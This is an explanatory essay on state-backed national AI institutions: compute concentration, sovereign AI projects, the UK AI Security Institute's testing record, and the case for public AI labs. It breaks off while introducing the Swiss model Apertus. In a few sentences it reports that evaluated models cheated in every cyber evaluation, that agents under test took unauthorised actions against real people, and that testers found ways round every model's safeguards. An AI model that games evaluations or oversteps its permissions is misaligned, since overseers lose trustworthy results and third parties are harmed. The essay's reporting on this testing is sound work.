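# Publicly backed national AI institutions: whether one could make a country safer, and what happens when many countries build them

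## The proposal and the kinds of institution it covers

A publicly backed AI institution is any body that builds, funds or tests artificial intelligence (AI) with a state's money, ownership or mandate. Examples include a government laboratory that trains a language model, a ministry's venture fund, a company owned by a sovereign wealth fund, and an office that tests other people's models for dangerous abilities. Governments have set up many such bodies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, usually to promote growth, security or independence from foreign suppliers. A further proposal is that such an institution could make its own country safer during the AI transition, the period in which advanced AI changes a country's economy, security and government, with the dangers this brings. The proposal might work for one country but go wrong if many act on it at once.

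### Who has the computing power

Most countries use AI that companies elsewhere built. A few firms, nearly all of them American or Chinese, make the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models existing at a given time. Of the 64 top large language models just one is European, according to the columnist Soumaya Keynes, in *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*

The cost of compute, the specialised chips and computing time needed to train and run AI models, explains much of this. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, so a small country pays less than a large one. But the cost of training doesn't depend on the number of users, so Denmark would pay as much as the United States to train the same model. The paper projects that the leading training run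 will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster of machines will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion.

The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The first two figures date from May 2025, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compared the performance of large AI chip clusters by country. Newer estimates differ a little. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, attributes 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share may be lower there only because the method is different, since the earlier count adds up clusters and the newer one follows chips across borders. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance* reports an estimate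 of 80% for the United States and 5% for Europe, from a group that wants Europe to build much more. In all of these estimates, countries other than the United States and China together have less than a fifth.

Estimates of a country's AI compute depend on whether they count chips by location or by owner. A data centre near Frankfurt that Amazon owns would count as German by location and American by ownership. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A country can therefore host a lot of compute that its government has little control over.

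Abecassis and colleagues see a dilemma for middle powers, which are economically advanced or influential states, other than the United States and China, with no frontier AI developer of their own. If such a state adopts American or Chinese systems, it becomes dependent on them, and the supplying state could then copy sensitive data, withhold the best capabilities or cut off the service. If it limits its use of foreign AI, it falls behind in productivity, science and military strength. How serious the dilemma is depends on whether suppliers would really exploit their customers' dependence, and on whether a cheaper fallback exists. The obvious fallback is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

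Many governments have responded with programmes for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can build, run or keep using without another state's permission. This independence can only be partial, because no country can separate entirely from the research networks, supply chains and stores of data that AI depends on (Brookings Institution, 2026). *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) reports that the designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer at Cambridge, avoided Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, because Nvidia's proprietary software could have tied them to its hardware. They chose Intel and Dell instead, so Dawn still relied on American suppliers.

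### From "AI nationalism" to sovereign AI

The British investor Ian Hogarth predicted much of this in *AI Nationalism* (2018). He argued that machine learning would upset the economic and military balance between states, and that governments would respond by supporting national champions, which are private companies that a government favours with money, contracts or political support because they are domestic. He listed nine things a state could do, roughly from the most common to the rarest, starting with research grants, continuing through subsidised venture capital, direct investment and purchases from domestic firms, and ending with blocked takeovers and nationalisation. He expected states to make more use of the rarer measures. His test case was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have stopped the sale, and even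 whether it should buy the company back.

Hogarth did not think the trend was good in itself. He warned that a race between states could speed up AI development, and he wanted AI eventually to become a global public good controlled by an international non-profit organisation. Yet in the same essay he favoured national programmes for smaller countries. He believed that the stronger Britain, Canada, Singapore or South Korea became in the short term, the more likely the world was to reach that shared arrangement later. He said little about how this would happen, except that a country with its own AI has a credible place in negotiations.

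Hogarth's argument about cost has held up less well. In 2018 the leading companies spent hundreds of millions on compute, which was small compared with a government's budget, so he concluded that Germany or Singapore could in theory compete directly with the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues project costs so high that they doubt any single middle power could keep up without something like a war economy. Hogarth also complained that Britain was spending about £500 million on AI over several years, and wondered what would happen if it spent something nearer its £45 billion defence budget. In 2026 Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies.

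A second line of thought came from scholars and campaigners who worried less about foreign governments than about concentrated corporate power. They asked governments to supply AI resources themselves, an idea they called "public AI". They argued that a public body could pay for useful work that profit-seeking firms neglect, and could compete in markets with very few sellers. Sitaraman and Parek note that supporters disagree about what qualifies. Some mean services that a government runs itself. Others would include government purchases from private firms, or any publicly accessible tool that serves a public purpose, whoever made it. Sitaraman and Parek define public AI as government efforts to develop any of four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications.

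In an early critique, AI Now Institute's essay collection *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024), the editors concluded that national AI policies had largely reinforced the idea that AI deserves state attention and money, and they wanted any claim of public benefit scrutinised. Governments went ahead anyway, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 across 67 countries by mid-2026.

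The total is a better guide to how widely the idea has spread than to how much anyone has built. When a project's budget is published, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) counts an infrastructure project if it has at least $2 million of public money, and a model or data project if it has at least $250,000. It also counts projects that exist only as formal commitments. Two in five of the countries have just one project. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, infrastructure makes up 59% of the total, models 32% and data 9%. Most model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign open-weight model, and three-fifths of those foreign models are American. Developers have trained about 40% of the national models from scratch, but CNAS reports that two-thirds of these have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). By comparison, Kimi K3, from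 the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

Counting supercomputers is similarly misleading. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found 44 public or public-private AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, up from three in 2018, and 41 in North America. Yet Europe has a far smaller share of the world's compute than North America.

### Who owns it, who directs it, what it makes

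Governments call quite different institutions "sovereign", "national" or "public", so these labels are a poor guide. It is more useful to ask who owns an institution, who decides what it does, and what it produces.

| Kind | Owner | Who directs the work | What it produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI lab | Public bodies, which may also run it | Scientists or officials with a public mandate | AI models for public use | The Swiss institutions behind the Apertus model |
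| National champion | Mostly private shareholders | The company's managers, with the government as patron or customer | Commercial models and services | Mistral in France |
| Evaluation body | The state | Officials and technical staff | Tests of AI models for dangerous abilities or failures; it builds none for sale | The UK AI Security Institute |
| State investment fund | The state | An investment team chooses companies, which then run themselves | Stakes in private companies | The UK's Sovereign AI fund |
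| State-controlled company | The state, or funds that its rulers control | Managers who answer to the state | Commercial models, data centres and services | Humain in Saudi Arabia |

These differences affect safety. Whoever directs a developer can hold back a model that fails a test, but an investor with a small stake can only ask the developer to do so. An evaluation body has no model of its own, and its influence depends on whether developers give it access and whether anyone acts on its findings.

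Sitaraman and Parek, who work on technology policy at Vanderbilt University, sort national programmes differently, into four approaches based on the relationship between the state and private industry.

In outsourced provision, the government obtains AI resources from private firms. The American pilot of a National AI Research Resource gives researchers computing time, data and model access, and companies such as Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic donate most of these. India's programme secured discounted use of more than 18,000 AI chips for an initial 36 months from ten companies, which keep the machines. Outsourcing is the fastest route, but it makes the government dependent on its suppliers, and the government may never learn enough to judge what it is buying.

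In a networked collaboration, the government provides the money, and universities and non-profit institutes make the decisions. New York State uses this model for Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, and Canada uses it for its AI research institutes. Such networks are easy to start because most of their members already exist, but they struggle to match private companies for money and talent.

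Under state-corporate fusion, as in China and the United Arab Emirates, the state works through companies and investment funds in which it holds a large interest. This gives the government direct influence over AI development, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether a given decision serves the public or the individuals involved. Sitaraman and Parek doubt that a country could copy this approach unless its government already controlled large companies or its leaders were themselves investors.

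A public option is a service that the government funds and runs alongside private ones. One example is Japan's ABCI computing system, which is open to both public researchers and businesses. Public options require steady funding and a technically skilled government.

Sitaraman and Parek made the scheme for economic policy, and it is useful for that. They compare the approaches on state capacity, dependence on private firms, market competition, national security and inequality, but not on the chance that an AI system itself causes serious harm. Their argument about capacity comes closest. They argue that governments learn how to buy and regulate AI by building it, and lose that knowledge when they outsource. That is plausible, but they support it with general books about innovation policy and government software, not with a comparison of regulators in countries that took different routes.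 Their definition of public AI also leaves out regulation and other governance work, and CNAS sorts its projects into infrastructure, models and data. Neither scheme covers evaluation bodies, so a count of national AI institutions based on these two surveys would miss the only kind whose whole job is safety.

### Cases that are hard to sort

Britain's Sovereign AI fund invests in startups like an ordinary state investment fund, but it also offers them computing time and fast visa decisions. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* gives its size as £500 million and its usual investment as £1 million to £10 million, on market terms. According to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, a startup can get up to a million hours of chip time on public supercomputers, and companies that receive investment get visa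 decisions within a working day. At the launch on 16 April 2026, the government named one investment, in Callosum, whose software makes different kinds of chip work together. It also named six other startups that would receive computing time. The fund agreed a right of first refusal with several of these, which lets it invest in a later funding round.

By the autumn the fund was also a customer. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes a scheme in which startups develop tools for the health service, cyber defence and other public needs, and keep the intellectual property. The November Budget added £140 million. According to *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade association techUK, £60 million of this is for the fund to spend on physical and industrial AI, and £80 million is for procurement.

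The state owns the fund, but Liz Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, promised that an investment committee would choose companies "free from political interference". The chair, James Wise, remains a partner at the private venture firm Balderton, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*. Yet Rachel Reeves, the chancellor at the time, spoke at the launch of supporting "strategic national champions". The fund is structured as an investment fund, but its purpose is to support national champions. It involves three of the four Vanderbilt approaches, since the supercomputers are a public option, the procurement scheme is outsourced provision, and the shareholdings are a very mild form of fusion.

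The investment in Fractile, a chip designer, shows how mild the terms are. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* reports a funding round of more than £500 million and values the company at over £5 billion. If the fund kept to its £10 million ceiling, it supplied less than 2% of the round. An investor of that size does not steer a company, and a right of first refusal gives the state no say in how a startup tests its models. The fund lists "Trust, Safety & Assurance" among its five priority sectors, so it may well pay for safety tools. But when the UK government announced the terms, it mentioned no safety test that a recipient must pass.

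In the Gulf, the state both owns and directs AI institutions, and it can be hard to distinguish the state from the investor. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as its chairman, to build data centres and Arabic-language models. Humain is state-owned and state-directed, although it sells its services like any other firm. The United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. Members of its royal families invest in AI projects as private individuals and also head government agencies that guide regulation, so the scale of state involvement is often unclear, as Sitaraman and Parek note. They nevertheless class Falcon, the country's publicly owned language model, as a public option. Under this arrangement, a ruler who wanted to delay a risky release would not have to persuade a private board, but if the owner and the regulator are the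 same person, nobody independent can insist on the delay.

A third case has been proposed but not built. *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), published in March by the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, sets out a plan for a national open-source AI lab. The institute argues that Britain cannot raise the capital to lead at the frontier and does not need to. The lab would grow out of i.AI, the government's in-house team for building AI tools. Its staff would adapt open-weight models for fields such as health, write software that departments could share, prepare valuable datasets and maintain open-source code that others depend on. The lab would have a small permanent core, with fellowships for outside contributors, and would report to the AI minister or to the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

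This is a public AI lab in its ownership and direction, but a borderline case in what it produces, because it would modify other people's models and train no frontier model of its own. Whether that amounts to sovereignty depends on the future supply of open-weight models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading states to resist the release of open models as these approach dangerous levels of ability, which would widen the gap to closed models. The Tony Blair Institute argues that specialised tools will still need adaptable models, and that small, efficient models will beat large ones at some tasks however far ahead the closed models get. That seems right for a hospital that wants a dependable tool for reading scans, but it is much less reassuring for a country whose attackers have the better model. The same lab might therefore protect a country well against some of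 the dangers of the transition and hardly at all against others.

### Two claims and three fears

The proposal contains two claims. The first is that a publicly backed AI institution can make its own country's AI transition safer. The second, the replication claim, is that national AI institutions succeed more often when many countries have one. The second does not follow from the first. Each new institution could help the others if they share test results and tools, but it could also set them back if they bid against each other for the same chips and researchers.

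Critics fear three results when countries act without coordinating. The first is fragmentation, where effort is split among projects too small, too similar or too incompatible to achieve what they could together. The second is a race to the bottom, where each competitor lowers its safety standards because the others might. The third is private-company dominance, where a few companies set the terms on which countries get and use AI.

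## Which dangers a country can reduce by itself

A government that expects no help from other countries needs four premises to justify paying for an AI institution on safety grounds.

1. Some serious dangers of the AI transition depend on decisions that people make inside the country.
2. The country's existing firms and ministries handle those dangers badly.
3. A publicly backed AI institution would handle them better.
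4. The improvement is greater than the same money would buy through regulation, through resilience (the ability to withstand an attack or failure and recover from it) or through expertise hired from outside.

If the first three are true, the institution makes its country safer. The fourth matters because an institution could do some good and still not be worth the money.

### At home, at the border and abroad

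The first premise is plainly true of the AI that a government uses. AI tools now help read a third of the chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service, according to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update by the British science ministry, DSIT. The ministry also wants software to help officials decide planning applications, eventually almost instantly. If such a tool misses tumours or misreads plans, British officials can restrict it or stop using it, no matter who made the underlying model.

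Other dangers come from relying on a foreign supplier. An imported model may have a fault that its buyers overlooked, or the terms of supply may change. In June 2026, European users lost access to two Anthropic models because of an American export-control decision, as the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament. The importing country can partly reduce these dangers by choosing another supplier or keeping a substitute ready, but it can't repair the model or change the laws of the supplier's country.

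A country can't protect itself from the remaining dangers by refusing to import foreign models. A criminal may still use one to attack the country's banks, or a foreign developer may lose control of a system.

| What an institution can do | Danger decided at home | Danger decided at the border | Danger decided abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Check a tool before a hospital or ministry relies on it | Compare suppliers and look for hidden faults | Look for dangerous abilities, if the developer allows it |
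| Warn | Advise the department to delay or withdraw the tool | Tell ministers which services depend on one supplier | Tell banks, hospitals and utilities what attackers will soon be able to do |
| Supply a fallback | Keep the older procedure working | Keep an open-weight model ready to run | Little use against an attacker |
| Train officials | Teach them to question the tool's results | Teach them to write contracts and change supplier | Rehearse a crisis with them |
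| Strengthen defences | Limit the data and systems that the tool can reach | Isolate imported software from vital systems | Repair weak software, prepare for epidemics |

Few institutions could do all of this. An evaluation body can test, warn and train. A fallback needs a public AI lab, or at least public computing capacity. Most of the defensive work is the job of the people who run hospitals and power grids.

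A sceptic can accept the whole table and still object that the worst dangers start abroad. Suppose a country of five million people has an AI institution that never makes a mistake. It reports that a new foreign model could help someone create a dangerous virus, but the developer, on another continent, releases the model anyway. A small group in a third country uses it to make the virus, which arrives by air a few weeks later.

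Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a pandemic has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill 50,000 of the country's people, so the expected loss is 500 lives a year. If the institution's warning leads the government to stockpile masks and plan for vaccines, and this cuts deaths by 40%, the expected loss falls to 300. The chance of a pandemic is still 1%, because only people abroad can change it. If the developer had delayed the release until it had better safeguards, and this had halved the chance, the expected loss would have been 250 without any preparation at home, and every other country would have benefited too.

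The example is a serious objection to any claim that one country can make itself safe. It is a weaker objection to the first premise, which requires only that some dangers depend on choices at home, and 200 lives a year is a lot for a country of that size. The share of a danger that a country can reduce by itself also varies with the danger. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that most successful cyber attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and missing backups. A foreign developer influences how skilled the attackers are, but the owner of each computer decides whether to update it. The example also assumes that the developer ignores the warning. If the developer listened, the institution could reduce the danger at its source.

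### Who already looks after these dangers

The case for the second premise is that companies and ministries have opposite weaknesses. A company understands its model but profits from releasing it early, and it bears little of the harm if the model helps a criminal in another country. A ministry would be blamed for that harm but seldom has staff who can examine the model. The essay *AI Safety Institutes*, on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that public involvement is needed for some tests because they touch on national security and require information that only government bodies may handle.

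But a country could instead enlarge the regulators and cyber security agency it already has. The British government takes this view of most AI. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the AI Security Institute would get statutory powers, the minister offered none and answered that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the future*, argues, however, that creating a new body with a clear purpose may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than restructuring an old one, which uses up time and political goodwill. She also warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist, so a badly chosen purpose can constrain policy for years.

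Both sides have a point, but about different dangers. A medical-device regulator is the natural body to test X-ray software, but it is much less clear which existing body should test whether a general-purpose model helps people make biological weapons. The first two premises are in tension because dangers that depend on choices at home often have a regulator already, while those without one tend to come from models made abroad, over which a new institution has the least control. The single-country argument is strongest if an institution can influence foreign developers or give enough warning for the country to improve its defences.

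### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has tried this on the largest scale. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. That November, at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he announced a public testing body, the AI Safety Institute. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It studies cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, the manipulation of people, and AI systems that escape human control.

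The government gave it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, and it has over 100 researchers. The New York Times puts its total public backing at £360 million and its American counterpart's 2026 budget at about $10 million. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000. Many of the staff nevertheless turned down far larger offers from AI companies, so low public pay has been less of an obstacle than expected, at least for a body of this size.

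The institute's access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements with developers. A company lets the institute test a model before release, the institute reports what it finds, and the company decides how to respond. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, either before or after release. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had kept from the public because the model was good at finding flaws in computer networks. The institute published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model.

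Five months later, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the company had left out the British testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes an unnamed US official who called this standing policy for every new frontier model. British ministers negotiated, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country "reliant on someone else's technology"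 has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

The institute had done nothing to lose its access and could not have restored it alone. A voluntary agreement with a company turned out to also need the consent of the company's government.

### What the institute has found

The institute publishes test results, research papers and free software that others use to run tests. Its first joint evaluations with the American institute, in late 2024, covered one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later it summarised two years of testing in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Safeguards had improved too. The time the institute's testers needed to find a general way round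 a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, although they still found a way round every system they tested.

Later results were more worrying. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis reported, its estimate was four months. In July the institute found that recent open-weight models were about four to seven months behind closed frontier models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

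That gap helps a government estimate how long it has to act on a warning. If the institute finds a new hacking ability in a closed model, attackers may be able to download something similar about half a year later, with no company watching how they use it. Defenders have until then to repair their systems, or less time if attackers manage to misuse the closed model itself, so the warning is more useful the faster they can make repairs. Narayan said in October that a central monitoring service had cut the time government departments take to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. At the old speed, a single repair could use up a quarter to two-fifths of the warning period.

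The institute reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Testing can also be dangerous. In 2026, AI agents under evaluation took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*.

### What developers and ministers did about it

By the institute's account, developers respond to its findings. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the faults his team reports and then tell the team what they have done. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by the institute's director at the time, reports that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse exposed dozens of vulnerabilities. Testers also need increasingly long to get past safeguards,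 which is consistent with this account. But the companies have their own safety teams and commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway, and the published figures don't show how much.

The institute's effect on ministers is easier to trace. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos, two ministers cited the institute's results in a letter to business leaders and urged boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting. The institute has also run crisis exercises for national security officials and others across government.

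The clearest case came in November 2026, when the institute's directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, they were "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to oversee and control it. The next day Burnham told MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

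A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, also helped cause it. The government believed that the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised". The institute can evidently get a warning to the head of government within a day, but it is harder to know whether the warning would have moved him without an attack. Three years of expert testing didn't prevent the attack, since the institute doesn't run the department's computers.

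### What it cannot compel

The institute can't order a developer to submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault, and developers don't tell it how they train their top models. In a study of twenty jurisdictions, most evaluation bodies also lacked the power to act on their results. Britain's parliament has had trouble getting information from a developer too. METR, an independent evaluator, wrote a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Anthropic published it with parts blacked out. When a committee of MPs asked for the full text, the company refused on commercial grounds. The committee's chair replied on 4 December, asking to see it in confidence (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

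The main objection to the third premise is that an institution that can neither see everything nor stop anything may only describe a danger that others control. In Britain, companies repaired faults and ministers issued warnings based on the institute's work, which partly answers the objection. But this does not address cases where a developer finds the repair too expensive or wants to release the model first.

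In October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that Britain needs foreign models for its own defence and that regulation already slows their arrival. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. A developer that dislikes the rules can leave the British market, and British defenders would then lack models that attackers could still use against them.

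Outsiders also have some difficulty judging the institute. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and agencies. The government declines to give what Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called "a running commentary" on the models it tests. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. Secrecy is sensible for results that would help an attacker, but it means the public has to take part of the third premise on trust.

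### The AI Sentinel proposal

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute proposed a more ambitious body, provisionally called AI Sentinel. It would have been a national laboratory that studied, tested and helped to control the most capable models. Within five years it was to become the core of an international regulator, somewhat like the agency that inspects nuclear facilities. The institute treated research and regulation as one job, arguing that nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write lasting rules.

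Sentinel would have gone further than the AI Security Institute in three ways. First, its scientists would have designed new kinds of AI that are easier to understand and control. The proposal included this work because of concern that companies were focusing too heavily on language models. The AI Security Institute mostly leaves such work to others, although it coordinates a fund for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, which had £27 million for 60 projects by February 2026. Second, companies would have given Sentinel the code and other details of their models, voluntarily at first and perhaps later by law. Third, participating governments would have refused to buy any model above a certain level of ability until its developer had put it through Sentinel's tests.

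The plan set a high minimum for funding. It used DeepMind's former budget of about £1 billion a year as a reference point and favoured funding nothing over funding a laboratory too small to matter globally. This was too pessimistic about testing, since the AI Security Institute has had far less money and other governments have still used it as a template. The warning may still be right for the part of the plan that Britain did not adopt, which was to design a new kind of AI and train it at scale. That would cost much more than testing other people's models.

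The purchasing rule is the most interesting difference for a country acting alone. A government can refuse to buy a foreign company's product without having any authority over the company, so the rule would let it put pressure on developers abroad. The amount of pressure depends on how much the government buys. One country's orders may be too small to change a developer's plans, and the proposal relied on other countries joining.

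### Whether the money would do more elsewhere

The fourth premise has the least evidence behind it. Besides the institute's £240 million, DSIT lists an £11 million fund for new ways to check AI products and two funds, worth £12.5 million together, that help regulators build skills and try new approaches. The extra money for regulators, who oversee AI in places like British hospitals and banks, is about a twentieth of what the institute received to study models that are nearly all foreign. The comparison is rough because regulators also have their ordinary budgets. If all that mattered were where decisions about AI are made, the government should have given more to the regulators than to the institute. Its choice makes sense only if the foreign dangers are much larger or much more neglected than the domestic ones.

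The open letter of April 2026 gives critics a good argument for spending on defence instead of testing models. In it, the ministers described the institute's alarming results, then asked businesses to take the same precautions that experts already recommended against ordinary cyber attacks. They could have asked for these without any testing, and the institute's budget would pay for a lot of software repairs.

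A defender of the institute can reply that the tests showed how urgent the precautions had become, and that good defence increasingly needs AI. In two government pilots, frontier models helped to find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in public systems, and officials need some expertise to choose such models and use them safely. These are fair reasons to have a capable testing team, but weaker reasons to keep enlarging it. Once a government knows that attackers are improving quickly, another month of repairs probably protects it more than a slightly more precise estimate of how quickly.

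The remaining alternative is to buy expertise, which would suit many countries better than running their own institute. A private evaluator faces the same limits on access, as the redacted METR report shows, and can't normally handle state secrets, but hiring one spares a government from recruiting a hundred specialists. Cost matters too, because low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and the most informative ones "may be expensive", as the institute warned in July 2026 (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). The cost of testing a model, like the cost of training one, doesn't depend on a country's size, so a country of five million would pay more than ten times as much per person as one of seventy million.

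Such a country could instead use results from Britain or the wider network of national institutes, and spend its own money on defences. It would still want a few specialists to judge whether foreign results are reliable and to find out which of its own hospitals run the vulnerable software, since a test in London can't show that.

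## Whether public backing makes an AI developer safer

The British AI Security Institute tests models that others build. Many governments also fund models of their own, and some supporters expect a publicly funded developer to be more careful than a private one. That developer may be a public AI lab or a national champion, and an argument that is true of a public lab may not apply to a national champion.

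### The case for public AI

The best-known advocates of public AI include Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) blame many of AI's harms on the business strategies of the companies that make it. They argue that these companies are in an arms race they created, and that weak regulation lets them leave everyone else to bear the consequences. A public developer could train on properly licensed data, choose a model size that balances cost with usefulness, and supply the result at cost, like a utility.

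One argument that public backing makes a developer safer is that a public lab has no shareholders, so it loses less than a company does by delaying a model to fix a fault. If the lab also publishes its data and methods, outsiders can look for faults that its staff missed.

The advocates also expect a public lab to answer to voters. *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) illustrates this with the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, which included talk of gun violence. Employees wanted to alert the police, but the company overruled them. After the shooting, an OpenAI representative met the provincial government without mentioning the conversations, and the company went to the police only after that meeting. Schneier and Sanders want democratic institutions to set the rules for such cases.

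OpenAI made a public decision in private when it chose not to report suspicious conversations to the police, but public ownership would not have solved the underlying problem. A reader of Schneier's blog asked whether a national chatbot would have to watch every resident. If it reported suspicious conversations, it would be a state surveillance system, and if it didn't, it would do no better than OpenAI did. Public ownership changes who makes the choice, which matters, but it doesn't make the choice easier.

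*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a paper from Vanderbilt University, argues that the first people to encounter a new model with unexpected and dangerous abilities should be government employees who answer to the public, rather than executives whose incentives are mainly economic. The paper therefore says the American government should be able to build and test frontier models itself.

Lockwood, an engineer who has worked on government supercomputing, argues in reply that to build such models the government would have to compete with the largest AI companies, which would be unworkable even on an American budget. He also ridicules the idea of "more affordable mission-driven staff", since AI companies pay so much more. The British institute's success in hiring suggests that he is too pessimistic about recruiting a team of a hundred testers. His objection about cost is much harder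 to answer, especially for a country smaller than the United States. If only a frontier developer encounters new dangers first, a public lab several years behind will never be in the position that the Vanderbilt paper describes.

### Politics and secrecy

An AI developer without shareholders can still face political pressure. A minister who has promised voters a national model by a certain date has a reason to rush the work, and a lab may want to please the minister if it depends on next year's budget. Lockwood finds it absurd to think that anything a government makes would be free from conflicts of interest or the whims of powerful people.

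Schneier himself has supplied some of the evidence for this objection. Swissinfo's *Is Swiss AI a powerhouse for democracy?* reports that in 2025 he told a committee of the US Congress that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting team, had taken data from government databases and offered it to private companies such as Palantir. He said this did irreparable harm to national security. An American public AI lab would have answered to the same administration.

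Supporters reply that a public lab needs strong oversight. The Vanderbilt paper acknowledges the American government's history of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and asks for strict privacy rules and independent supervision. *Policy 101*, a briefing by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from a Harvard research group, calls for political oversight and public participation in any public AI. It also adopts a definition of public AI that includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies. These requests are sensible, but if the protection comes from independent supervisors and privacy law, public ownership would add little, because a government could apply both to a private company.

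Public ownership doesn't guarantee openness either. Unlike a company, a state can classify its laboratories' work, and the British government already declines to comment on much of its model testing. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit outside public control, publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models. Sanders and Schneier praise its transparency but note that it relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power.

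Openness also carries a risk when models are very capable. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies. Openness helps both people looking for faults and people hoping to exploit them, and the harm probably grows relative to the benefit as models become more dangerous.

### Apertus

The Swiss model Apertus is a good test of these arguments because public institutions built it and described the work in detail. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two Swiss federal institutes of technology, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it on 2 September 2025. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

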